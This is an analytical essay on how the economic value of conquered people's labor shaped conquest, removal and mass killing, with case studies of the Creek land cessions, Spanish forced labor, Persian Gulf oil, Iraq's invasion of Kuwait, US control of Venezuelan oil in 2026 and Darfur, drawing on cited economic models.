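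The settler population rose from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, which increased both the demand for land and the number of men available to fight for it. In 1807 Congress allowed the army to evict squatters, but it rarely had the army do so, and in 1830 it began giving squatters the first right to buy the land they occupied. Carlos and colleagues estimated from county data for 1790 to 1871 that even a few settlers in a neighboring county made a Native nation more likely to cede its land within the decade.

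However, the settlers' growing strength should by itself have made treaties cheaper for them, not rarer. If their chance of winning rises to 90 percent and their cost of fighting falls to 10, war is worth 80 to them and they will pay at most 20, but both sides still prefer a treaty. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded from the treaties that the government used its military strength to pay less for land. The political scientist Arthur Spirling found that the treaties' language also became harsher over the nineteenth century.

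Anderson and McChesney therefore offer another reason for war, the standing army. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, settlers before the Mexican War of the 1840s usually had to fight for land themselves or call on a local militia. A permanent army let them pass the cost to taxpayers, and it created officers who won promotion through battle. In the example, settlers who pay nothing for the war value it at 90. If officers and army suppliers together gain another 15 from the fighting, the groups pressing for war value it at 105, more than the land is worth. They would prefer a war to receiving the land as a gift, although the country as a whole would lose.

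Unclear ownership was another obstacle, because a buyer gains little from a treaty if he cannot tell who has the authority to sell. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* includes uncertain land rights on the Plains in its account of the model.

The data fit this account fairly well. In every decade from 1790 to 1840, treaties with Native nations far outnumbered battles. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades and rose sharply after the Civil War, which had greatly enlarged the army. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. A summary by the International Center for Law & Economics dates the turn toward war earlier, to about 1830.

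But settlement also reached the Plains in the same period, and in 1862 Congress chartered a transcontinental railroad across land that Native nations had not ceded. The government had already raised large forces without much of a standing army. Access Genealogy lists 13,418 soldiers for the Creek wars of 1813, 1814 and the 1830s, and 41,122 for the war in Florida. History News Network's *When Numbers Make Bad History* also objects to judging early American power by the size of the army, since the government drew on state troops, settler paramilitaries and Native allies as needed.

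The treaty count is also a poor measure of voluntary trade. Nearly all the land the Creeks lost between 1790 and 1832 counts as ceded by treaty, including the 22 million acres they gave up after the Battle of Horseshoe Bend. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models this kind of pressure. The settlers first choose how much violence to use, which can include driving off game or spreading disease as well as killing. The Native nation then chooses how strongly to resist. Finally, the settlers offer a price, and the nation either accepts it or fights for the land.

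In this model the settlers use violence before making an offer because violence lowers the price. A nation that depends more on settler goods is easier to satisfy with a payment, so open war becomes less likely. The deerskin trade left the Creeks reliant on imported guns and cloth, which may have weakened them in this way. In 1773 the Creeks and Cherokees ceded about two million acres to Georgia to cancel their debts to traders.

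Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo also found that outside support which makes resistance easier reduces the settlers' violence and raises the price they pay. Native nations had such supporters in the 1830s, the kind of intermediaries Galtung's chain of nonviolence depends on. Northern churches and petitioners campaigned against the Indian Removal Act, which passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Neither the campaign nor the ruling stopped the removals.

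### Replacing people instead of ruling them

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe thought that settler colonies work differently from colonies that live off local labor. British rulers in India, for example, taxed a population they did not want to replace. Settlers who mean to farm the land themselves gain nothing from the people already on it. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), Wolfe argued that such settlers try to dissolve Native societies and build their own on the land they have taken.

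Wolfe called this a "logic of elimination", but he distinguished it from genocide. Settlers can eliminate a Native society by killing its members, expelling them, or absorbing them until nobody is left to claim the land as a separate people. The policy of turning Creeks into planters with private plots can fit this description, as their deportation does.

He supported the distinction by comparing American racial rules. The child of an enslaved woman was a slave whoever the father was, which gave the owner another worker. But officials often treated a Native person with white ancestors as less Native, which reduced the number of people with a claim to land. The economic interests of slaveholders and land buyers explain why the rules ran in opposite directions. Contempt alone doesn't explain the difference, because white Americans held both groups in contempt.

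Wolfe's theory explains what settlers wanted better than it explains when they got it. Colonists in Georgia already wanted land in the 1750s, but they traded with the Creeks for decades because the Creeks were strong and the skins were profitable. The costs in Anderson and McChesney's model help explain the delay.

### Forced labor in Spanish America

Spain conquered regions with far more people and put them to work. From 1573 to 1812, it required more than 200 highland communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica.

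*Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) compares countries that Europeans colonized, using urbanization and population density as measures of wealth in 1500. It finds that the places that were richer then are poorer today, and attributes this to the institutions that colonizers set up. A dense population could supply forced labor for mines and plantations, and it often already paid tribute to a local ruler whom the Europeans could replace. Density also came with diseases that discouraged Europeans from settling. Europeans were more likely to settle in large numbers where the population was sparse, and these settlers wanted laws that protected their own property.

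In a 2003 article for the IMF, Acemoglu gave forced labor in Central American mines as an example of the first kind of colony and the United States as an example of the second. Carlos and colleagues object that this leaves out the people who already owned the land. In the United States, Native nations' property rights weakened as those of settlers grew stronger.

Population density affects the choice between ruling people and removing them because it determines how much labor comes with each acre. The Creeks' 22 million acres came with very few potential workers, while in highland Peru the people were a large part of what Spain had conquered. But a dense population is also harder to expel, and the colonizers may have lacked settlers to replace it. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of Spain's choice came from the value of labor and how much from the difficulty of removing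 and replacing people. Acemoglu and colleagues were trying to explain modern incomes, so their results are only indirect evidence about why conquerors spared or expelled people.

The Spanish needed Native workers but still treated them harshly. On Hispaniola and other Caribbean islands, forced labor and epidemics destroyed most of the Native population within a few decades, and Spanish colonists imported enslaved Africans to replace it. The mainland population also collapsed, but many Native communities survived, partly because the Spanish state wanted their tribute and labor.

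### Disease, slavery and substitutes

Disease helped to thin the Southeast's population long before removal, leaving few workers on a great deal of land, which made removal cheaper and more attractive. Epidemics after the Spanish expeditions of the sixteenth century may have killed 90 percent or more of the region's people, although Carlos and colleagues note that recent scholars think earlier work overstated the effect of European diseases. Disease cannot explain how the Creeks lost their land, however, because their numbers roughly doubled between 1715 and the 1830s, partly through taking in refugees.

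English colonists also made heavy use of Native labor. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *English Trade in Deerskins and Enslaved Indians* describes how traders supplied guns to one group on credit and demanded captives in payment. The armed group raided its neighbors, who then had to take captives of their own to buy guns for defense. Raiders sold thousands of people, mostly women and children, and many went to Caribbean sugar plantations. The trade declined after 1715, when the Yamasee and other nations rose against the English in a war that nearly destroyed South Carolina. The colonists concluded that enslaved Africans were "safer and more profitable".

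The settlers had other workers, and later planters relied on them too. Wolfe said in The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism?* that the taking of Native land and the enslavement of Africans went together. Alabama's enslaved population rose from about 118,000 in 1830 to about 254,000 in 1840, the decade in which the army removed the Creeks. The planters badly wanted labor, but not from the Creeks, who knew the country and had armed relatives nearby. Enslaved Africans, like Germany's eastern workers, had neither advantage.

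Native labor therefore had some value to planters, but they could replace it. Suppose a Native worker on a plot would produce 30 a year for a planter and cost 25 to feed and control, leaving a gain of 5. If an enslaved African on the same plot would also produce 30 but cost only 15, including the purchase price spread over several years, the planter would gain 15. He would do better by replacing the Native worker as long as removal cost him less than the extra 10 a year was worth. The federal government paid for most of the Creeks' removal, so that cost was low for Alabama's planters.

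Only part of the pattern holds. People did lose protection when the conqueror could do better without them, even though their work still had some value. The fur trade had protected the Creeks because nobody else could supply deerskins as cheaply, and they lost that advantage when the deer disappeared.

Some Americans did consider using Native labor again. According to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, after the Civil War the Union Pacific's chief engineer, General Grenville Dodge, proposed making Plains Indians grade the railroad bed under army guard. The government rejected the plan, and the company relied mostly on Irish immigrants and war veterans.

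## Persian Gulf oil: wealth that needs few workers

Alabama's planters wanted to take the Creeks' land and remove the Creeks, but they still needed people to pick the cotton. Oil production needs far fewer workers. Saudi Arabia's state oil company has about 70,000 employees, not counting contractors, and pumps roughly 9 million barrels of crude a day. At $70 a barrel, that crude is worth more than $3 million a year per employee.

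Most of this income is resource rent, so a conqueror should have little to fear from noncooperation. The oil fields cannot be moved, and a foreign crew can replace a local one. Strikes can still disrupt production. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers cut their country's output from almost 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million within weeks, which helped to bring down the shah. But a ruler can guard, bribe or replace a workforce that small much more easily than the half million miners of the Ruhr.

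States have rarely started conflicts to get oil, even though producing it takes few workers. In *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, Meierding (2020) counts 180 clashes between 1912 and 2010 over territory known or thought to hold oil or gas. Countries started only about 20 of them to get the oil. She calls these "oil spats" because they were brief and mostly killed nobody. Germany and Japan invaded oil regions in the Second World War, but they were already at war and short of fuel. Iraq is the only country that began a major conflict by seizing a neighbor's oil, when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The price of oil seems to make little difference. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion to her book, Meierding notes that states avoided wars for oil both when a barrel cost less than $10 and when it cost more than $145.

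### What a soldier could have produced instead

In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) explain this restraint through the conqueror's own economy. The opportunity cost of an army is the value of what its people and machines could have produced instead. A country with productive workers therefore gives up more for every soldier it sends abroad. But productivity also makes armies more effective, so it needs fewer soldiers for a given conquest.

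In a simplified version of the argument, the cost of a conquest is the number of soldiers it takes multiplied by the opportunity cost of each one. The opportunity cost is proportional to civilian productivity, C, and the number of soldiers needed is inversely proportional to military productivity, M, so the total cost is proportional to C/M. If C triples while M doubles, the country needs half as many soldiers but each costs three times as much, so conquest becomes 50 percent more expensive. If instead M triples while C doubles, conquest becomes a third cheaper.

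The outcome therefore depends on what kind of technology countries invest in. Coe and Markowitz document that most investment in innovation has gone to civilian technology since at least 1950. Rising productivity should then have made conquest less profitable, even for countries whose armies became far more powerful.

The oil and gas reserves of the Persian Gulf seem a very tempting target for conquest. Nobody has fought a war to conquer them as a whole, but the costs of comparable wars can set bounds on the likely profit. The Iraq War that began in 2003 gives a plausible minimum for American costs, since the United States invaded and occupied only one of the Gulf's oil states. Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 gives a plausible maximum for Iraq's costs, since Iran had about three times Iraq's population and was a much stronger opponent than Kuwait or Saudi Arabia.

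For each dollar's worth of oil gained, conquest would have cost the United States more than $2 in 2003 and Iraq about 75 cents in 1990. These figures include the cost of both fighting and holding the territory.

We can see both effects in the size and budgets of the two armies. In 2007 the United States had about 150,000 troops in Iraq and spent about $130 billion on the war, or almost $900,000 per soldier. By the end of its war with Iran, Iraq had about a million men under arms. Estimates of its military spending vary widely, but most come to between $20,000 and $60,000 per soldier in 2007 dollars. The United States used about a seventh as many soldiers, but by most estimates each one cost roughly fifteen times as much or more. The two armies faced different enemies, so this is only a rough comparison.

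Better technology helped the United States much more in the invasion than in the occupation. American and British forces took Baghdad in three weeks from an army that had fought Iran for eight years. They then spent years patrolling Iraqi cities, where tanks and fighter jets are poor substitutes for soldiers on foot. Much of the cost was therefore repression cost, which arose because hostile people lived there, whether or not anyone wanted their work.

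Most of the earlier cases depended on the value of the conquered people's labor, but the opportunity cost of conquest depends on the value of the conqueror's own labor. That cost is high for rich countries partly because their citizens could be doing more valuable work. If machines could do a soldier's job, the opportunity cost would be whatever else those machines could have produced. The same would be true of an AI's machines and computing power.

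### Iraq in Kuwait

Iraq ended its war with Iran owing tens of billions of dollars, some of it to Kuwait. It needed a high oil price to pay its debts, but Kuwait was driving the price down by pumping more than the quota set by OPEC, the exporters' cartel. Saddam Hussein told Arab leaders in May 1990 that every dollar off the price of a barrel cost Iraq a billion dollars a year. On August 2 his army invaded Kuwait and overran it in about two days, which left him in control of around a fifth of the world's known oil reserves.

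Saddam Hussein could not sell Kuwait's oil because the United Nations imposed a trade embargo within a week of his invasion. Early in 1991, an American-led coalition drove his army out. The retreating Iraqis set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Iraq later paid $52.4 billion in compensation, finishing in 2022.

The estimate that conquest would have paid for Iraq must have left out this retaliation, since Iraq ended up with no Kuwaiti oil. Even a moderate risk of retaliation could have wiped out the profit. Suppose the conquest costs 75 and the oil is worth 100 to Iraq if Iraq keeps it. A one-in-four chance that outsiders will take the oil back before it earns anything reduces the expected benefit to 75, so Iraq only breaks even.

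Saddam apparently thought the risk was high. Meierding, writing for the political science website Good Authority in 2016, reports that his regime's records show he expected the United States to try to force him out. She concludes that greed for oil cannot explain the invasion. On her account, he believed Washington had prompted Kuwait to overproduce oil to ruin him, and he saw invading as his only chance of survival. His deputy Tariq Aziz said after the war that the choice was to be "hit inside your house and destroyed" or to go out and attack.

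Chardell (2023), in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, comes to a similar view. Saddam expected the Soviet retreat to leave the United States without a rival for about five years, until Japan and Germany restored the balance. He feared that the Americans and Israelis would use their freedom in those years to destabilize his government. Chardell argues that Kuwait's oil was a means of breaking up this supposed plot. Saddam told a visitor that fall, "The battle is broader than Kuwait."

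This evidence explains why Saddam took such a bad gamble, but the oil still mattered. He thought the conquest would save him because he expected to earn money from it. Meierding accepts that he wanted higher oil prices and relief from his debts, and objects only to treating these motives as the whole explanation. Her conditions for such an attack also include the value of the oil, since the ruler must believe that he faces ruin and that foreign oil could prevent it. He must also have a neighbor he can beat and no other way to raise the money.

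### Which obstacles depend on people

Meierding argues that oil wars are rare because an attacker faces four obstacles. Invasion is expensive and may damage the wells and pipelines. Local people may resist the occupation and attack the oil industry or its staff. Other countries may respond with sanctions or armies. Foreign companies may refuse to supply the money and expertise the industry needs.

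| Obstacle | Where the cost comes from | If the conqueror needs no human labor |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Defending armies, damaged wells and pipelines | Remains |
| Occupation | Attacks by people who live there | Remains as long as the people do and policing is costly |
| International response | Embargoes and foreign armies | Remains, though an embargo matters less to a conqueror that does not trade |
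| Investment | Foreign companies that withhold money and skills | Largely disappears if the conqueror has its own capital and equipment |

Only the investment obstacle comes from needing people to cooperate, and most of those people are lenders and engineers in other countries. Losing their cooperation is the same kind of loss that Brooks predicts for knowledge economies. Oil depends more on human skill than it appears to, because an army can take an oil field in an afternoon, but maintaining its output takes years of drilling and repairs.

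Hostile residents can also make a territory hard to occupy, even if the occupier doesn't need their labor. About half of Kuwait's roughly two million residents fled during the Iraqi occupation, and Iraq brutally suppressed resistance by those who stayed. Neither Kuwaiti resistance nor a shortage of workers ended the occupation.

Meierding argues that these obstacles also explain why states once fought for gold, spices and salt but have rarely fought for oil. By 1912, when oil had become valuable enough to fight over, nationalism had made foreign rule harder to impose and opposition to conquest was growing. Oil also required more equipment and foreign capital than those goods, and countries could usually buy it. According to Good Authority, President Ford's administration considered seizing Middle Eastern oil fields in 1975, after the energy crisis of the early 1970s, but decided that it would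 cost too much.

In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2021), Meierding argues that the four obstacles deter even the most powerful countries. But the rarity of oil wars does not by itself prove that they lose money, since states might have feared retaliation when everything else favored an attack. A reviewer of her earlier work, writing on H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, thought she was probably right but could not know without putting numbers on the costs. Coe and Markowitz supplied numbers and found that the conquest would have been profitable for Iraq, while Meierding maintains that wars for oil have never paid. Most of the disagreement goes away if their figure leaves out retaliation. Iraq could probably have afforded to take and hold the oil, but other countries did not let it keep what it took.

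### Norm or interest

Kuwait's strongest protection was therefore the international response. Many scholars attribute such responses to a norm against conquest, the shared rule that states may not take territory by force. The United Nations Charter made this rule law in 1945. In the norm's best-known success, governments that agreed on little else refused to recognize Iraq's annexation of Kuwait. If the norm works, it protects a country regardless of how productive its people are, so it does not weaken when their labor loses its value.

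But the coalition also had selfish reasons to fight. De Soysa, Gartzke and Lie (2011), in *Oil, Blood, and Strategy*, argue that powerful oil importers protect oil-producing states because a war among them would threaten the world economy. In Kuwait, the norm and this interest both favored intervention, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. Neither depended on the Kuwaitis' labor, but the importers' protection did depend on their need for oil.

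De Soysa and colleagues argue that this kind of protection encourages oil exporters to act more aggressively themselves, because they expect help if they get into trouble. Meierding thinks the American military presence in the Gulf also backfired in 1990 by strengthening Saddam's belief that the United States meant to overthrow him.

The norm and the importers' interest can undo a conquest only if somebody is strong enough to act on them. Iraq had a much stronger opponent in 1991. A conqueror stronger than every possible coalition would face disapproval and perhaps an embargo, but it could keep the oil.

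### How far the estimates reach

Coe and Markowitz's results cover only the Gulf. They chose it because it was a tempting target, but it is also unusually well protected and home to tens of millions of people. Conquest elsewhere would therefore not necessarily be even less profitable for a rich country. A thinly populated place with valuable minerals might return more relative to the cost of conquest, although its total value would be smaller.

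The American figure also depends on how well the Iraq War approximates a war to seize oil, which the United States never fought. American leaders spent much of the money trying to build a new Iraqi state and keep order in its cities. A conqueror who wanted only oil could have fenced off the fields, left the cities alone and saved a great deal on patrols, but would still have had to guard hundreds of miles of pipeline, which insurgents in Iraq attacked regularly. A crueler occupation might also have been cheaper, as Liberman's work on France would suggest, or it might have provoked more resistance, as German policy did in the east.

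American soldiers are well paid, but their pay was a small part of the cost of the Iraq war. In the mid-2000s, a service member's pay and benefits came to roughly $100,000 a year, and the war cost about another $900,000 a year for each soldier in Iraq. Halving military pay would have lowered the total by about 5 percent, when the United States needed a fall of more than half to break even. Cheaper labor throughout the American economy would have made more difference, because the contractors who cooked the meals and the factories that built the armored trucks also had to compete for expensive workers.

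Iraq's military budget, by contrast, understates the cost of its army, because Iraq drafted its soldiers and paid them less than they could have earned elsewhere. The budget also leaves out the lives of the Iraqis who died in the war with Iran, at least 100,000 by most estimates. Saddam could ignore much of these losses because other people bore them and, unlike an American president, he did not have to answer to voters.

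The two countries differed in other ways. Iraq could drive its army into Kuwait, while the United States had to ship its army halfway around the world. The contrast fits the theory that productivity makes conquest less profitable, but with only two countries we cannot separate the effect of productivity from the effects of distance or form of government.

Markowitz has also studied the benefits of conquest. In *Productive Pacifists*, Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020) link a country's desire for conquest to its dependence on land rents, meaning income from farmland, minerals and other resources of the land. A government that depends on these rents can increase them by taking land, while one that depends on what its factories and offices produce has less to gain from territory. They use this to explain why conquest for profit has declined and why some states still have strong economic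 reasons to attempt it.

Iraq in 1990 fits this description, since nearly all its export income came from oil. But Kuwait and Saudi Arabia fit it too, and they had the motive for conquest but lacked the military strength. If human labor lost its value generally, governments could earn little by taxing wages, and land, energy and minerals would probably account for more of their income. The theory implies that territory would then become more attractive, for the same reason it attracts states living on rents today, unless the machines that replaced the workers were themselves the main source of wealth.

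### Venezuelan oil since January 2026

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas, and the United States took control of the country's oil exports. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that rich states cannot profit from seizing oil. President Trump told reporters in July that the United States had taken in more than $13 billion and "paid for that war many times over," according to Ya Libnan's *Trump says U.S. has sold more than $13 billion of Venezuela oil* (2026).

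That figure is the revenue from the sales, not the American gain. Lee and Goodman (2026), in *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela*, describe a KPMG accounting report for the State Department. According to the report, sales through September totaled $12.26 billion, including small amounts of gold and other goods, and almost 99 percent of the money went back to Venezuela. Only $168.6 million remained in the American-managed account. The wider US military campaign in the Caribbean cost $647 million, according to News Americas' *A $647 Million US Caribbean Operation Has Killed 205 People* (2026). Even if the United States kept everything left in the account, it would recover only about a quarter of that cost.

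The United States has gained in other ways. It decides which companies may buy the oil and approves how Venezuela spends the proceeds. *Venezuela's Oil Exports to the US Hit a Seven-Year High* (Fernández, 2026) reports that shipments to the United States reached 786,000 barrels a day in July, out of Venezuela's total output of about 1.12 million. But the oil sells on the open market, so American refiners still pay for it.

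A deal announced in late August could be worth much more. According to ABC News' *What we know about Trump's deal* (2026), a new company partly owned by the American government received 100-year rights to 17 fields with 65 billion barrels. The United States gets an effective 55 percent of the output, including the right to buy oil at cost. If the fields eventually produce a million barrels a day and the United States saves $20 on each barrel of its share, it would gain about $4 billion a year, several times what News Americas reports for the whole campaign.

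Nobody knows whether the fields will produce that much. Venezuelan officials hope for $100 billion of investment, but neither government has made clear who will pay. Bob McNally, a former energy adviser to President George W. Bush, told the Associated Press that investors will remain cautious, since a future president could withdraw and Venezuela has twice thrown foreign companies out. So the raid has not yet removed Meierding's investment obstacle.

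None of this contradicts Coe and Markowitz, because the United States has not conquered Venezuela in their sense. It left the government in place under Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, on condition that she "toes the US line" (Naharnet, *Trump announces deal for huge US stake in Venezuelan oil reserves*, 2026). By November the two countries had agreed to cooperate militarily (Armas, Sequera and Stewart, *Hegseth, in Caracas, announces US-Venezuela military partnership agreement*, 2026). Venezuelan officials and police still govern the country, much as Vichy's did for Germany, so the United States has avoided most of the cost of repression that it bore in Iraq.

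The high opportunity cost of American soldiers therefore protects better against occupation than against coercion. A raid lasting a few hours takes little of a soldier's time, and the threat of another can win concessions, as in Fearon's model. The norm against conquest did not prevent this coercion either, and no coalition has tried to reverse it, as one reversed Iraq's conquest of Kuwait. But ruling through a local government leaves the United States dependent on Venezuelans. When much of the state oil company went on strike in 2002–03, output fell from about 3 million barrels a day to under a million. The government broke the strike by firing some 18,000 employees, and the industry lost much of the expertise it now hopes to buy back from foreign companies.

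## Darfur and mass killing since 1945: resource income against the value of labor

Oil may change how a government treats the people it already rules, though it has seldom led a state to conquer its neighbor. A government loses revenue when it kills or expels taxpayers, but it loses much less if its income comes from oil. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models this difference and tests the model on data from the decades after the Second World War. The paper predicts that mass killing is most likely where resource rents are large, workers produce little, the population consists of a few large groups, and institutions make the rulers share the rents.

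Their model is about governments and rebels rather than foreign conquerors, but it is useful here because output per worker is one of its variables. We can set that output to zero and see what protection the population still has.

### Darfur in 2003

Darfur is the westernmost region of Sudan and roughly the size of Spain. *The Conflict in Darfur, Sudan* (de Waal 2022), an expert statement for the International Criminal Court, puts its population in 2003 at about 6 million, most of them farmers and herders. Early that year, two rebel groups that recruited mainly among the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples took up arms against the government of Omar al-Bashir. The government gave weapons to militias from Arab herding groups, known as the Janjaweed. They burned villages, raped and killed many of the inhabitants, and drove the rest away.

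In an earlier version of their paper with the same title, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) use Darfur as their main illustration. They cite estimates of 70,000 to 400,000 deaths and 1.8 million people displaced. On their reading, several dangerous conditions coincided: Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, a peace agreement with southern rebels was expected to bring elections, workers still produced little, the state was weak, and foreign governments were slow to intervene.

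### What the rulers can promise

The model has two groups, one of which holds power. The population is N, of whom M belong to the ruling group. Each person produces β a year, and the country also earns resource rents of R, so its yearly income is R + βN. A war destroys a one-time amount d. Both groups value next year's income at δ times this year's, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient groups.

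If nothing outside the country limits what the rulers do, peace holds as long as

R < (d − βN)(1 − δ) + δβM

This condition follows from a simple version of the game. Suppose the rulers can kill or expel the other group at any time when it is not fighting. They would then take all of this year's income, and from next year they would have the rents and their own output, R + βM. They would lose only the other group's future output, which is β(N − M) a year. They therefore cannot credibly promise the other group more than the present value of that output, δβ(N − M)/(1 − δ), because they would gain by breaking a more generous promise.

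The weaker group's alternative is to rebel. Suppose its chance of winning equals its share of the population, (N − M)/N, and the winner of a war eliminates the loser. Victorious rebels would get this year's income minus the war damage, and the rents plus their own output from then on:

R + βN − d + δ(R + β(N − M))/(1 − δ)

Peace holds if this prize, multiplied by the chance of winning it, is worth less than the most the rulers can credibly promise. Rearranging the terms gives the condition above. When that condition fails, the result is Fearon's case of a war that starts because no agreement will last.

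In a population of 100 with a ruling group of 60, a discount factor of 0.9, war damage of 200 and output of 1 per person, peace holds up to rents of (200 − 100) × 0.1 + 0.9 × 60 = 64. At that level, the future output the rulers can promise the other 40 people is worth 360, the same as a 40 percent chance of a rebel victory worth 900.

If people produce nothing, the threshold falls to 200 × 0.1 = 20. A country with rents of 40 would stay at peace in the first case and fight in the second. To match our definition of worthless labor, β must be the value of what a worker produces minus the cost of keeping and controlling him.

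When β is zero, the rulers can promise the weaker group nothing, and its only protection is the damage a war would do. That damage makes rebellion not worthwhile even if the group were certain to win, so the group doesn't rebel and the rulers have no uprising to fear. But the rulers would still lose nothing by killing the group, and in the model they refrain only because they would gain nothing either.

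Patience weakens this protection. The damage happens once, while the winner collects the rents every year, so the more a group values the future, the less the damage matters relative to the rents. The table gives the highest rents at which peace holds in the same example.

| Discount factor | People produce 0 | People produce 1 | People produce 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 68 | 82 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 64 | 86 |
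| 0.99 | 2 | 60.4 | 89.6 |

Productive people lose much less of their protection when rulers are more patient, because such rulers also put more weight on the output they would lose by killing them. In this example, greater patience makes peace safer once each person produces more than 1.25.

### When sharing makes killing pay

So far the rulers could keep whatever they liked. The 2010 version concentrates on rulers who must give the other group a share of the government's budget in proportion to its numbers. Elections, pressure from foreign donors or fear of another revolt may force them to do this. Killing or expelling members of the other group then reduces tax revenue, but it also reduces the share of the budget that the survivors can claim.

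Suppose again that 60 people rule 40 others and that each person produces 1. A 20 percent tax brings in 20, or 12 if the 40 are gone. The table shows how much of the budget the rulers keep with and without the 40.

| Oil income | What the others must receive | Rulers keep if the others stay | Rulers keep if the others are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Nothing | 50 | 42 |
| 30 | Half a proportional share | 40 | 42 |
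| 10 | Half a proportional share | 24 | 22 |
| 10 | A full proportional share | 18 | 22 |

Rulers who can take everything have no reason to kill people who pay taxes. Once they have to share, killing can become profitable, and the more fairly they have to share, the less oil income it takes to make it so. If people produced nothing, there would be no tax revenue to lose, and having to share any oil money at all would make it profitable to remove the other group.

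Outside intervention against killing has the opposite effect from pressure to share. In the second row, killing or expelling fewer than 10 people would cost the rulers more in lost taxes than it saved them. Esteban and colleagues find that rulers in the model either kill on a large scale or not at all, so foreign governments that could keep the number low enough would prevent the killing altogether.

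The model assumes that rulers who kill people lose only the output of the dead. It leaves out soldiers' pay, sanctions and the rulers' own scruples. It also treats expulsion as equivalent to killing, since either reduces the other group's claim. These omissions make mass killing look more profitable than it usually is, but they do not affect the comparison between productive and unproductive people.

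### Where the oil lay

Sudan's oil lay outside Darfur, in neighboring Kordofan and farther south. Companies searched southeastern Darfur in the 1970s, but de Waal writes that nobody reported a commercially viable field.

This is less damaging to the model than it seems, because the model's rents go into a national budget. Rulers in Khartoum could in principle gain by shrinking any group with a claim on that budget, wherever it lived. But the killing would have had to lower the group's share of Sudan's population. The deaths came to somewhere between 1 and 7 percent of Darfur's people, and most of those who fled stayed in Sudan, many of them in camps. Births outnumbered deaths even during the war, and by 2022 Darfur had 9.5 million people. If the government meant to weaken the region's claim on oil money by reducing its population, it achieved very little. It could still have hoped to keep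 displaced people from voting.

The government in Khartoum had also found that it could simply refuse to share, which was easier than killing. The *Black Book*, an underground publication of 2000 by disaffected Islamists who later led one of the rebel groups, counted government ministers by region. Kordofan and Darfur together had about a third of Sudan's population, but only 28 of the 202 ministerial posts it listed for 1989–99. The northern region had 5 percent of the population and 120 posts. In the model, rulers who can discriminate this freely have little reason to kill. Esteban and colleagues would answer that the expected elections threatened to end the discrimination, but their reading then depends on what Bashir's government feared from those elections, which cannot be determined from the oil figures.

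### Counterinsurgency by militia

De Waal gave a simpler explanation in *Counter-insurgency on the cheap*, written for the London Review of Books in the summer of 2004. In April 2003 the rebels attacked the airport at el Fasher, destroyed half a dozen military aircraft and kidnapped an air force general. The army was tired and overstretched, so the security officers who had run Sudan's wars since 1983 did what they had done several times in the south. They found a local militia, armed it and let it do as it pleased. De Waal contrasted this with the southern oilfields, which he thought the government had cleared of people to secure the oil.

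The timing of the attacks supports him. Bloodhound, a report that collected accounts of attacks on 372 villages between January 2001 and September 2005, dates 69 percent of the attacks to the year beginning in April 2003. Rebels committed only 3 percent. Reporters and aid workers probably missed more of the early attacks than the later ones, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a sharp rise just as the rebellion became serious.

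The government had also used militias of Arab cattle herders in 1985–89, a decade before Sudan began exporting oil in 1999. Oil money may have paid for some of the weapons in 2003, but Khartoum did not need it to adopt the strategy of using militias.

Politics in the south also affected the timing. *Sudan what kind of state what kind of crisis*, a London School of Economics paper, notes that intermittent fighting in Darfur since 1987 became a full insurrection as the southern war neared a settlement. De Waal thought the security officers might welcome a war that derailed the settlement, since peace threatened their agencies.

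The value of labor still mattered. Burning villages was a cheap way to fight only because the government earned little from them. Darfur was the poorest region of northern Sudan, and the government's economic strategists wanted to concentrate on the area around the Nile. Darfurians had long supplied labor to central Sudan, especially the huge irrigated farms of the Gezira scheme, but their work at home brought the government little. The rebellion explains the timing of the government's attack better than oil does. The government's small stake in Darfur's output helps to explain why it was willing to let the militias destroy so much.

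### The militias and the land

The militiamen had their own reasons to fight. De Waal describes a nomadic clan, the Jalul, who had no territory and depended on grazing their camels among other people's farms. Drought and the spread of farming broke down this arrangement in the 1980s. In 1994 the government restored the chiefs' power to distribute land but gave them no money to govern with. De Waal calls this "a charter for local-level ethnic cleansing". Attackers in 2003 cut down fruit trees and wrecked irrigation ditches so that the farmers would have less to return to and a weaker claim to the land. *Local violence and international intervention in Sudan*, from the Norwegian research institute CMI, also warns against treating such conflicts merely as reflections of national politics.

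Olsson and Siba (2013), in *Ethnic cleansing or resource struggle in Darfur?*, tested these explanations on 530 villages in southwestern Darfur. They examined how Janjaweed attacks related to each village's ethnic makeup, access to water and land quality. All three appear to have mattered, but ethnic makeup consistently mattered more than the other two. Villages dominated by the main rebel groups were the most likely targets.

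That result could mean that the attackers hated these groups, or that they used ethnicity as a rough guide to who was helping the rebels. A list of which villages burned is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Olsson (2010), in *After Janjaweed?*, found that newcomers later occupied almost a quarter of the villages. They were most likely to settle where surface water was available, the soil was good and many former residents had fled. Olsson and Valsecchi (2010), in *Quantifying Ethnic Cleansing*, estimated that 57 percent of the targeted groups' members had left the area, reducing their share of its population from 70 to 46 percent.

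The violence hardly changed the relative size of the groups nationally, but it changed it greatly in these villages. The model therefore fits the militias better than the government they fought for. Like the settlers in Georgia, the newcomers wanted the land and did not need the people on it, though they had to replace the farmers' work with their own. According to de Waal, the main limit on a good harvest in most of Darfur is finding enough people to weed the fields in the rainy season, so an empty farm was worth less than a cultivated one.

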